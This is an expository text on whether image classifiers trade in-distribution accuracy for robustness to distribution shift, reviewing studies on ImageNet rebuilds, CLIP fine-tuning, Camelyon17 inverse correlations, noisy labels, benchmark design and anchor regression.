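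The experiments used synthetic data, in which the researcher sets the strength of both features and knows which is the shortcut. An engineer working with photographs usually knows neither. The engineer could not tell from high robust accuracy whether adversarial training had weakened or strengthened the model's reliance on the shortcut, and would need to test the model on data in which the shortcut no longer holds.

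## ImageNet and its successors: accuracy and robustness rising together

Models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy usually also have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy when they are tested on new photographs that no attacker has altered. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because the models lie close to a rising line when OOD accuracy is plotted against ID accuracy. The pattern is the strongest evidence against a general trade-off, and much of that evidence comes from tests on ImageNet.

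### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same ImageNet test photographs for almost ten years, so some of the progress might have come from tuning models to those photographs. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by repeating the original procedure (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

Recht and colleagues took candidate photographs from Flickr with upload dates close to those of the originals. Paid online workers saw the candidates in grids of 48 and picked those that showed a given object. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. The researchers also put original test photographs into the grids to measure their selection frequencies. For each class, they then drew ten new photographs with a spread of frequencies similar to that of the originals,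 for a total of 10,000.

Most models lost between 11 and 14 percentage points on the new set. The best one fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5 to 44.0. Chance cannot explain such drops, since the sampling error with 10,000 photographs is about one point. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and a simple formula predicted the new scores:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

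Each point of accuracy gained on the original test set came with slightly more than a point on the new one. If researchers had merely tuned their models to the original test set, the later models, which had been tuned more, should have gained less on the new set than on the original.

The drop seems to come from small differences in how people selected the photographs. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same candidates. When they required a selection frequency of at least 0.7, average accuracy was only 3.2 points lower than on the original test set. When they took the ten most frequently selected photographs in each class, it was 2.1 points higher. All three new sets had correct labels, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between them. This is about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few networks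 of similar accuracy.

Recht and colleagues illustrate how a ranking can survive such a change by giving each photograph a difficulty and each model a skill. The chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², a model with skill s has accuracy Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, models with skills 1 and 2 score 76 and 92 per cent. On a harder test set with μ = 0.5, they score 64 and 86 per cent. Both lose accuracy, but the more skilful model stays ahead. A trade-off cannot occur in this illustration, however, because each model has the same skill on every test set.

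Recht and colleagues found the same pattern when they rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set, where the slope was 1.69. They also tested an adversarially trained network, which fell almost exactly on the line. Its resistance to small pixel changes gave it no extra protection against this natural shift.

### Measuring robustness from the line

If OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy anyway, a higher OOD score does not show that a robustness technique works. Taori and colleagues therefore measure how far a model stands above the line:

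effective robustness = OOD accuracy − the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from the model's ID accuracy

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, seven of which were natural shifts. It fitted a line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on the shifted data for 78 ordinary models, then compared the other models with that line. The line accounted for practically all the variation between ordinary models on ImageNetV2, a rebuilt version of the ImageNet test set. It accounted for 95 per cent on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and 83 per cent on the noisiest set of video frames.

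One of the most accurate models, EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), was trained on 300 million additional images. Its accuracy dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the 8.6 predicted by the line, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points. Another network trained on the same 300 million images was 0.2 points below the line. Larger and more varied training sets were the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, but they did not always help.

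Effective robustness can also rise when a model becomes less accurate both in and out of distribution. Taori and colleagues scored models on the hardest frame among neighbouring frames of a video. On one such test, adversarially trained networks stood 6.7 points above the line on average. But ResNet-50 networks with a robustness technique of this kind were 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than the ordinary ResNet-50. They had moved above the line by losing ID accuracy.

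### How widely the line holds

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues extended the test to more than 3,000 models, including older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. They plotted accuracy on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 97.7 per cent about 2. The scale stretches differences near 100 per cent, where each further point is harder to gain. It also turns the difficulty formula above into an exact straight line.

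The table gives R², the share of variation for which the line accounts.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixel noise | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst region, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
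| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |

For the shifts with a close fit, changing a network's size, regularisation, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line. Stopping training early, for instance, did not make a network unusually robust for its accuracy.

Random pixel noise was one of the exceptions. Miller and colleagues offer an explanation based on a model with two normally distributed classes. In this model, linear classifiers fall near a line if the shift rescales the data evenly and moves the class means in a random direction. Equal noise in every direction breaks the pattern when the original variances differ, because it most harms classifiers that depend on small, precise inputs, such as the one with weights 1 and 20 in the previous section. To check this, they gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs, and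 R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

How a test set is built matters too. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one ResNet-50 network misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than this network scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Miller and colleagues found no clear line on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can make the line slope downwards.

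### Why similar models fall on a line

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), Mania and Sra attribute the line to the models' similarity to one another and the mildness of the shift. Suppose three models have accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 per cent, and each gets right everything that the weaker ones do. The second model then gets right an extra 10 per cent of the photographs, and the third another 10 per cent. These shares are the gaps between the models' accuracies, so if a shift changes both by about the same factor, the three models stay close to a line. If the shares instead became 40 per cent and zero, the accuracies could be 50, 90 and 90, and the models would no longer lie close to a line.

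Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, such shares changed by factors between about 0.7 and 1.4, apart from additions of less than a point. For the three perfectly ordered models, this keeps the middle one within 5.5 points of the line through the other two. Real models are only roughly ordered, but for any two of 66 ImageNet models, the weaker was right and the stronger wrong on less than 9 per cent of photographs. The actual fit is much closer than these bounds require. On a probit scale, no model is more than about one point from the line. Mania and Sra do not know why the models are so similar.

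A rising line is also compatible with a fundamental trade-off. In the rain example, suppose the prediction is X1 + w(X2 − X1) and the interference with the umbrellas has variance 1. Raising w from 0 to 1/3 lowers the training risk from 1 to 0.56 and the risk under the shift from 1 to 0.67. Raising w further to 1/2 lowers the training risk to 0.5 but increases the risk under the shift to 0.75. If most forecasters used weights below 1/3, their accuracy and robustness would rise together, even though the best predictors for the two distributions differ. The line therefore describes the models that people have trained, and there could still be a trade-off among the best possible ones.

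### A larger test beyond ImageNet

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) examined a more varied set of tasks. They took networks of nine architectures, already trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned them by continuing to train them on data for a new task. This produced over 31,000 networks, and they compared ID and OOD accuracy on 172 pairs of datasets.

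Only some pairs showed a clear rising line. In others, networks with almost the same ID accuracy, often near 100 per cent, had very different OOD accuracy. For some pairs, every network failed on the shifted data, and the rest showed no clear relation. Wenzel and colleagues never found a falling trend and "did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness". They accept that such trade-offs may exist, but suspect they are uncommon unless someone selects the test data to produce them.

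These results count against the worry that more accurate networks generally depend more on shortcuts. They are weaker evidence about how much accuracy would be lost by removing a shortcut, because the networks were fine-tuned in the ordinary way, with or without random alterations to the training images. Even the best architecture made far more errors on OOD images than on ID images, at 36.4 per cent and 10.1 per cent on average.

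ID accuracy is also a poor guide for choosing between models with similar ID accuracy. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,000 variants of the vision transformer, a common type of image network, on eight shifted datasets. Within a group of variants, ID accuracy spanned about 1.4 points on average, while OOD accuracy spanned 3.8 points on average and almost 12 on one shift. This does not contradict the earlier lines, which covered models tens of points apart, because even small departures from a line can change the ranking when the range of ID accuracy is narrow. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on a second shifted dataset predicted OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy did, so an engineer choosing between similar models should collect such a dataset if possible.

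### CLIP and the effect of varied training data

In 2021 OpenAI's image model CLIP was the first model to score well above the line on a range of natural shifts. It learned from 400 million captioned images. One network converts an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a caption, and training makes the two lists similar when the image and caption belong together. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the task's labelled examples. ImageNet is therefore not strictly CLIP's training distribution, but these comparisons use CLIP's ImageNet accuracy in place of ID accuracy.

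The largest CLIP model scored 76.2 per cent on ImageNet and 70.1 per cent on ImageNetV2. The formula from Recht and colleagues predicts 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4 per cent on ImageNetV2, so CLIP's effective robustness was about 5.7 points. DenseNet-161, an ordinary network, scored slightly higher on ImageNet, at 77.1 per cent, but only 65.3 per cent on ImageNetV2.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, suggests that a zero-shot model cannot exploit patterns peculiar to ImageNet because it has not trained on it. Captions might also have helped, since they describe more than a single label does. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tests the effect of captions with models trained on ImageNet photographs and their original captions. These models fell roughly on the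 same line as classifiers trained on the same photographs without captions, so the training images seem to matter more than the captions. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models remain more robust than ordinary ones after fine-tuning on ImageNet, though less so than before, which suggests that zero-shot use does not fully explain their robustness.

According to *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP's advantage was also mostly limited to natural distribution shifts, and CLIP generally did no better than standard models on other kinds of shift.

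### How fine-tuning lowered OOD accuracy

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet made it more accurate there but often less accurate elsewhere. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, list these scores for the largest CLIP model before and after training a new final layer on ImageNet:

| Test set | Zero-shot | After training the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% |
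| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| ObjectNet | 70.0% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2% | 75.3% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.3% | 71.8% |

The model's accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet and 5.8 on ImageNetV2, the test set built to resemble ImageNet most closely, but fell on the other four test sets.

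Updating every layer of a pretrained model can give lower out-of-distribution accuracy than updating only the last layer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two methods on ten distribution shifts, starting from CLIP and another pretrained model. Average in-distribution accuracy was 85 per cent when every layer was updated and 83 per cent when only the last was, but out-of-distribution accuracy was 59 per cent and 66 per cent respectively.

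They explain this with a simplified linear network. As a small example, suppose the true target is 2x1 + 2x2. Pretraining has produced the feature x1 + x2, and the network multiplies this feature by a final weight that starts at 0. In the new training data, only x1 varies and x2 is always 0. Training the final weight alone sets it to 2, which gives the right answer for every input. Training all the weights together moves the final weight to about 1.25 and the feature's weight on x1 to about 1.6. Their product is 2, so the network fits the training data perfectly. But the feature's weight on x2 stays at 1, because x2 is always 0 in training. The prediction is now 2x1 + 1.25x2, which is wrong whenever x2 is not 0.

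The remedy is to train the final layer first and then the whole network. In the example, the final weight is already 2 when the second stage begins, so nothing needs to change. In the experiments, this two-stage method was about one point more accurate ID and ten points more accurate OOD than updating every layer from the start. So most of the loss came from the order of training, not from a conflict between the distributions. Kumar and colleagues expect the loss only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. On a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, where the shift is small, ordinary fine-tuning beat training the final layer alone on both measures.

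Wortsman and colleagues found another remedy, called WiSE-FT. They keep the weights θ₀ of the zero-shot model, fine-tune a copy to get weights θ₁, and average the two:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

The averaged model is the zero-shot model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. Both come from the same starting point, and accuracy stays high all the way between them, although averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually ruins them. WiSE-FT raised average accuracy on the five shifted sets in the table by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and it also raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. On six further shifts, using α = 0.5, it gained between 1.7 and 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning and lost at most 0.3 points on the original distributions.

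Changing α lets the user trade ID accuracy against OOD accuracy, but intermediate values can beat both original models on the shifted data, so WiSE-FT also reduces the trade-off. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 for users who know nothing about the shift. They also warn that users cannot tell from accuracy on the fine-tuning distribution which training settings will be the most robust.

### Whether the shifted tests were still new to the models

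Drawings are new to a network trained only on photographs, but they may not be new to CLIP, whose hundreds of millions of training images from the web probably include many drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by training CLIP models on two subsets of LAION, a very large public collection of captioned web images. One subset contained natural images and the other contained renditions, such as drawings. Each excluded the style of the corresponding test images.

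"In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization" found that training examples in the same style as the test images explained a significant part of CLIP's performance, and concluded that web-scale training creates only an "illusion" of OOD generalisation. Part of CLIP's apparent robustness to drawings was therefore ID accuracy. The result is less relevant to the 5.7 points on ImageNetV2, because that dataset consists of ordinary photographs.

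Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied the proportions of natural images and renditions and found the mixtures that worked best across both. Someone who needs a classifier for drawings can use this result by including drawings in the training data. It helps less with changes that are missing from the web, such as a hospital's new scanner, and CLIP's high scores on drawings are weak evidence that it would handle such changes.

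## Camelyon17 and other datasets where accuracy and robustness moved apart

On some datasets, the models with the highest ID accuracy do worse on shifted data than models with slightly lower ID accuracy. Researchers call this an inverse correlation. Wenzel and colleagues found none in their 172 pairs of datasets. In 2023 Teney, Lin and colleagues argued in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies had missed such cases because of how they chose their models.

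### Retraining the last layer on hospital tissue

Their main case is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals. The task is to tell whether an image shows a tumour, and the OOD test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images.

The creators of the dataset had already trained ten copies of DenseNet-121, an image network, differing only in the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. Teney and colleagues froze every layer except the last, which turns the network's features into a diagnosis. In each copy, they retrained this layer from scratch with ten new seeds and for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data). This gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 models, all trained by ERM.

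Models trained in this way tend to resemble one another. To get more variety, Teney and colleagues also trained last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushes the members of a group to rely on different features:

loss = classification loss + λ × sum over pairs (i, j) of [gradient of copy i · gradient of copy j]

A copy's gradient measures how strongly its output responds to each feature, and the sum also runs over the training images. Suppose there are two features and each copy's output is a weighted sum of them, so its gradient is its weights. Two copies with weights (1, 0) add 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 to the penalty. If the second copy has weights (0, 1) instead, the pair adds nothing. The penalty therefore favours the second pair, as long as both copies still classify well. Teney and colleagues set λ to 10 because this produced a wide range of ID accuracies, and they obtained 24,000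 further models.

For nearly all of the ten networks, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose among ordinary models trained for different numbers of epochs. The effect was small, and in some cases visible only on zoomed-in plots. The models trained with the penalty covered a much wider range and showed plainly that OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, although the shape wasn't equally clear for every network.

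When the shift is mild, increasing the weight on the umbrellas has the same effect in the rain example. Teney and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression, in which adding a spurious feature lowers the ID risk but raises the OOD risk if the feature's relation to the target changes enough.

Teney and colleagues tested only last layers on top of frozen features, a narrow class of models, so their experiment does not establish a fundamental trade-off on Camelyon17. They also point out that the best published methods for this dataset, which build in extra knowledge of the task, exceed both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in their experiment.

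### How a fixed training time hides the pattern

Suppose network A scores 96 per cent ID and 72 per cent OOD after one epoch, and 98 and 70 after ten. Network B scores 96 and 86 after one epoch, and 98 and 84 after ten. With ID accuracy on the horizontal axis, each network's two points form a falling line. But a researcher who keeps only the ten-epoch models would plot only (98, 70) and (98, 84), which form a vertical line, and ID accuracy would appear unrelated to OOD accuracy.

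Teney and colleagues reproduced, with their own data, the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported for Camelyon17. They kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and put all ten networks on one plot. OOD accuracy differed far more between pretrained networks than between epochs, so pooling the networks hid the differences between epochs.

Testing many architectures doesn't necessarily help, because different architectures often fail on the same images. Mania and Sra made a similar observation when explaining why OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. If most trained models are alike, a plot of them shows only part of what is achievable and may leave out models that are less accurate ID but more accurate OOD.

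### Five other datasets and the choice of a model

A result on one dataset could be an exception, so Teney and colleagues tested five more, which they say they chose without knowing what pattern to expect. They used ordinary training and standard alternatives, such as resampling the data to balance the classes, but not the diversity penalty. They recorded both accuracies after every epoch.

| Dataset and task | What changes | Relation between ID and OOD performance |
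|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of scientific preprints, 172 categories | Time period | Clear trade-off, both within and between methods |
| Waterbirds, two kinds of bird | Link between bird and background reverses | Inverse |
| CivilComments, toxic or harmless comments | Score on the worst group | Trade-off after fine-tuning, minimal when only the last layer is trained |
| Yearbook portraits, male or female | Time period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off at the highest accuracies |
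| Hospital records, readmission or not | Time period | Mostly rising |

Teney and colleagues count four of the five as showing inverse correlations, but the four are not equally strong evidence about natural shifts. The creators of Waterbirds built the reversal into it. On CivilComments, the "OOD" score is accuracy on the combination of label and topic where the model does worst, which can conflict with average accuracy even if nothing changes between training and use. The yearbook effect is slight. The preprint abstracts are the strongest case, since only the passage of time separates the two sets.

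Even so, the results undermine a common way of choosing models. Many researchers stop training at the epoch with the highest ID accuracy and discard any method that scores lower. If OOD accuracy peaked earlier, they discard the most robust models without testing them on OOD data. Teney and colleagues criticise a comparison of image networks for this reason. The comparison found that modern architectures beat methods designed for robustness, but it kept only the models with the best ID accuracy, so it could not have identified a method that gains OOD accuracy by giving up some ID accuracy.

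Teney and colleagues advise tracking several measures, including accuracy on more than one distribution. The size of the gain from doing this is less certain, because their plots mark the epoch with the highest OOD score in each run, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. An engineer would have to choose the epoch on one shifted dataset and measure the gain on another. Teney and colleagues also accept that nobody can yet estimate how often inverse correlations occur.

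### Noisy labels and irrelevant inputs

The line can also slope downward when a single classifier would be best on both distributions. Sanyal and colleagues prove this for data in which a few signal inputs determine the true label exactly. The remaining nuisance inputs are unrelated to the label, and the shift changes only these. A classifier that used only the signal inputs would make no errors before or after the shift, so there is no fundamental trade-off.

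The problem arises when some training labels are wrong and the model trains until it fits every label. The signal inputs cannot explain a wrong label, so the model has to memorise it by putting weight on nuisance inputs. These weights may do little damage on new ID data, but their effects can add up after a shift.

For a linear classifier that labels an example positive when its score is above zero, Sanyal and colleagues state three conditions:

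- Each nuisance input that the classifier uses has a weight of size at least τ and at most M.
- On average, the shift moves these inputs against their weights, by at least γ per unit of weight.
- No positive score exceeds τγk, where k is the number of nuisance inputs in use.

If the inputs shift independently, each with a spread of at most about σ, the chance that the shift overturns a positive label is at least 1 − exp(−Γ), where

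Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

and C is the highest positive score.

Suppose the classifier uses 100 nuisance inputs, each with weight 0.1, and its highest score is 2. The shift moves each input by an average of 0.5 in the harmful direction, with σ = 1. The average change in the score is 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5, more than enough to overturn even the highest score. Γ is 4.5, so the shift overturns at least 98.9 per cent of positive labels. With only 25 such inputs, the average change is 1.25 and the third condition fails. If the shifts are normally distributed, an example with a score of 2 then changes its label only about 7 per cent of the time. Each weight is the same in both cases, so the damage comes from the number of nuisance inputs the classifier uses.

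More data can make this worse when some labels are wrong. In a simulation with one signal input and 299 nuisance inputs, ID accuracy rose with the size of the training set whether or not some labels were wrong. OOD accuracy also rose when all the labels were correct, but fell when some were wrong. At the same error rate, a larger training set contains more wrong labels, and the classifier used more nuisance inputs to fit them.

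To test this on real images, Sanyal and colleagues used satellite photographs of 30 kinds of object, in a version of the data where an artificial link to region of the world helps predict the object. They corrupted labels with probability 0.5, trained more than 400 networks, and tested them on photographs without that link. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those that were more accurate on data with the link were less accurate on data without it. With clean labels, the two accuracies rose together. They also rose together, though less clearly, when the labels were noisy but the networks did not fit them all, for example because training ended early. An experiment on coloured digits likewise found that the two accuracies rose together at low noise, but that one fell as the other rose at high noise.

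A noise rate of one half is far above what most people would accept in a dataset, so the satellite result shows that the mechanism can occur, but not that it is common. The result also suggests two simple remedies, cleaner labels and earlier stopping, either of which would recover much of the lost OOD accuracy without requiring knowledge of causes.

### Whether a benchmark tests shortcuts at all

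One explanation for the rarity of falling lines in the large studies is that the standard test sets rarely contain shifts that reduce the accuracy of models relying on shortcuts. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and find that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test robustness to spurious correlations but its shift does not meet the conditions.

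*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) describes such a condition. The link between the label and a non-causal feature must reverse in the out-of-distribution data, or its signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough.

The rain example has a threshold of this kind. Rainfall has variance 2 and the noise in the umbrella count has variance 1 in training, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 2. Interference with variance v raises the noise variance to 1 + v. The causal predictor has lower risk than the mixed predictor only when v exceeds 2, which is when the ratio drops below 2/3. A benchmark with v = 1 would contain a real change in the shortcut and still rank the mixed predictor, which uses the umbrella count, first. If the link reversed, so that X2 = −Y + M, the mixed predictor's risk would be 3.5 and the causal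 predictor's would stay at 1.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets and found that only a few passed. Most still showed accuracy on the line, which they take as a sign of misspecification. Waterbirds satisfies the reversal condition by construction. For new benchmarks, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen objects to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

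The audit matters for causal regularisation because ERM often has the highest OOD accuracy on these benchmarks. If the shift leaves shortcuts useful, a penalty that removes them can only lower OOD accuracy, even if it works as intended. Failure on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the penalty would fail under a harsher shift.

A missing line does not prove that a benchmark tests shortcuts, since noisy labels can also remove the line. A benchmark that fails the condition may also still represent what happens in use. If hospitals differ only in ways that leave a shortcut helpful, an engineer deploying a model there has little reason to remove the shortcut. The audit is also compatible with the suspicion of Wenzel and colleagues that trade-offs are uncommon in practice.

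### Searching for images on which the line falls

An average over a whole test set can also hide a conflict between accuracy and robustness in part of it. According to Teney and colleagues, Kaplun and colleagues had already found a subset of CIFAR images on which accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches for such subsets in widely used benchmarks.

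They first trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each one classified correctly. Then they searched for a subset of a chosen size S on which ID and OOD accuracy had the lowest possible correlation across models, using probit-scaled accuracies. The correlation runs from −1 for a perfect falling line to 1 for a perfect rising one. Trying every subset would take far too long, so the search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to reduce

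correlation + λ(S − sum of the weights)²

The total stays close to S because of the second term. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count a correlation below −0.3 as inverse and one between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak.

| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest inverse subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
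| VLCS, objects from four photo collections | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.86 on the full chest X-ray set but −0.60 on the selected 55,000 scans. On the wildlife photographs, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a selected 1,000. The sketches in PACS had a correlation of 0.81 overall and only a small subset with a negative correlation, so the search does not find a large one in every dataset.

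Some subsets have recognisable contents. The selected wildlife photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out looked more like the training data, with animals centred and in daylight. In the chest X-rays, a label for less common conditions of the lining of the lungs applied to 68 per cent of the selected scans and 61 per cent of the full set. The share of scans with no finding was almost the same, at 39 per cent of the selected scans and 38 per cent of the full set, so a change in the balance of labels does not explain the result. Most of the other datasets have no such patient or scene information to check. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues asked AI models to describe the differences, but the descriptions were unreliable.

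### Does the search exaggerate the problem?

A search for failures will find some by chance, because among 70,000 scans the weaker models will happen to get some right that the stronger ones get wrong. If enough of these scans were selected, stronger models would score lower on them than weaker ones, even if no shortcut were responsible.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by using one group of models to select the subset, another to tune the search and a third to measure the correlation. A coincidence among the first group should vanish in the third, yet the inverse correlations remained. When they also tested on architecture families that had not been used in the search, the correlations on the chest X-rays changed in strength but the conclusion held.

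They also compared the selected subsets with simpler choices. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set. The examples that models most often misclassified had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't produce the negative correlation. Selected subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random ones would, even though the search ran separately for each size.

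These checks make coincidence an unlikely explanation, but the shares in the table don't measure how common the failure is, because a subset can grow without containing more failures. Suppose a model with high ID accuracy gets 40 of 100 images right and a model with lower ID accuracy gets 60. Adding 900 images that both classify correctly changes their scores to 94 and 96 per cent. The second model is still ahead on a subset ten times larger, even though the added images contain no failures.

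The correlation also doesn't measure how large the differences in accuracy are. If the model with higher ID accuracy is one point worse on 77 per cent of the scans and ten points better on the other 23 per cent, it is about 1.5 points better overall. MIT LIDS's *why its critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75 per cent of patients at another. This refers to average accuracy over a selected group, and doesn't mean that those models misdiagnosed most of the patients in it.

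The final test used new models but only images that the search had already picked. The result therefore shows that many kinds of network share a weakness on these particular scans, but not how many such scans another hospital would have. The wording of the claim also became more cautious. In the preprint, the rising line "is often" an artefact of aggregation, while in the conference abstract Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that it "can be" one.

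The model with the highest ID accuracy is still usually the better choice for a hospital whose patients resemble the full test set. In the example with gains of ten points and losses of one, the other model would be more accurate overall only if the selected group made up more than 91 per cent of patients. A hospital that treats mostly patients from that group, or needs to protect them in particular, has a reason to choose the other model, but it must first be able to identify them.

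## Causal regularisation in linear models

An engineer with data from several hospitals can use the differences between the hospitals during training. Causal regularisation does this by building the differences into its penalty. For linear models, statisticians can calculate how much protection a given penalty provides and how much it reduces ID accuracy.

### The safest predictor under unlimited shifts

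In a linear system, only the causal coefficients keep a bounded risk under every shift in the inputs, so they have the lowest worst-case risk when the shifts have no limit. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, write this as

b_causal = the b that minimises [ max over F of E_F[(Y − Xᵀb)²] ]

where F ranges over the distributions that interventions on the inputs X can produce. They attribute the theorem to Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2018). They add that on the training distribution the causal coefficients usually have a higher risk than least squares, sometimes by a large margin.

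The causal predictor wins this comparison because the set includes shifts of any size, however unlikely. In the rain example, let v be the variance of the interference with the umbrellas. A predictor with weight w on the umbrella count X2 and 1 − w on the pressure reading X1 has risk

(1 − w)² + w²(1 + v)

This is lowest at w = 1/(2 + v), where it equals (1 + v)/(2 + v). Even at v = 10, the best weight on the umbrellas is 1/12 and the risk is 0.92, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. For any limit the forecaster can put on v, some predictor that gives the umbrellas a little weight has a lower worst-case risk than the causal one.

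### Searching for stable subsets of inputs

The theorem doesn't tell a forecaster which inputs are causes. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues published in 2016, looks for them by comparing environments. As Kania and Wit describe it, the method regresses the target on every subset of the inputs, separately in each environment, and tests which subsets give the same regression everywhere. Suppose the forecaster has records from one environment with v = 0 and another with v = 1:

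| Inputs used | Regression at v = 0 | Regression at v = 1 | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Risk 2 | Risk 2 | Yes |
| Pressure | Weight 1, risk 1 | Weight 1, risk 1 | Yes |
| Umbrellas | Weight 2/3, risk 2/3 | Weight 1/2, risk 1 | No |
| Both | Weights 1/2 and 1/2, risk 1/2 | Weights 2/3 and 1/3, risk 2/3 | No |

Both subsets that contain umbrellas fail. Pressure alone passes, but so does the empty subset, because rainfall varies equally in the two environments. The records therefore don't establish that pressure is a cause. An environment with more variable pressure would also have more variable rainfall, which would rule out the empty subset.

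Each further input doubles the number of subsets, so 30 inputs give more than a billion. Kania and Wit also point out that the method does not allow for hidden variables that affect both an input and the target. The method also keeps or drops each input entirely, but a forecaster who expects mild interference would predict better with a reduced weight on the umbrellas.

### Anchor regression

Anchor regression reduces weights gradually. It needs an anchor, a variable that shifts the rest of the system without being affected by it, such as location, time period or experimental batch. The anchor has to be available during training but is not needed when the model is in use.

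Let r = Y − Xᵀb be the prediction error. Part of it, P_A r, is the best linear prediction of the error from the anchor A. The method minimises

E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²]

At γ = 1 the two terms sum to the ordinary squared error, so the result is least squares. Raising γ more heavily penalises errors that correlate with the anchor. As γ grows without limit, the result approaches two-stage least squares, the standard estimator for instrumental variables. An instrument is an anchor that affects the target only through the inputs and is unrelated to hidden causes. If the instrument is valid and shifts the inputs in enough ways, two-stage least squares gives the causal coefficients.

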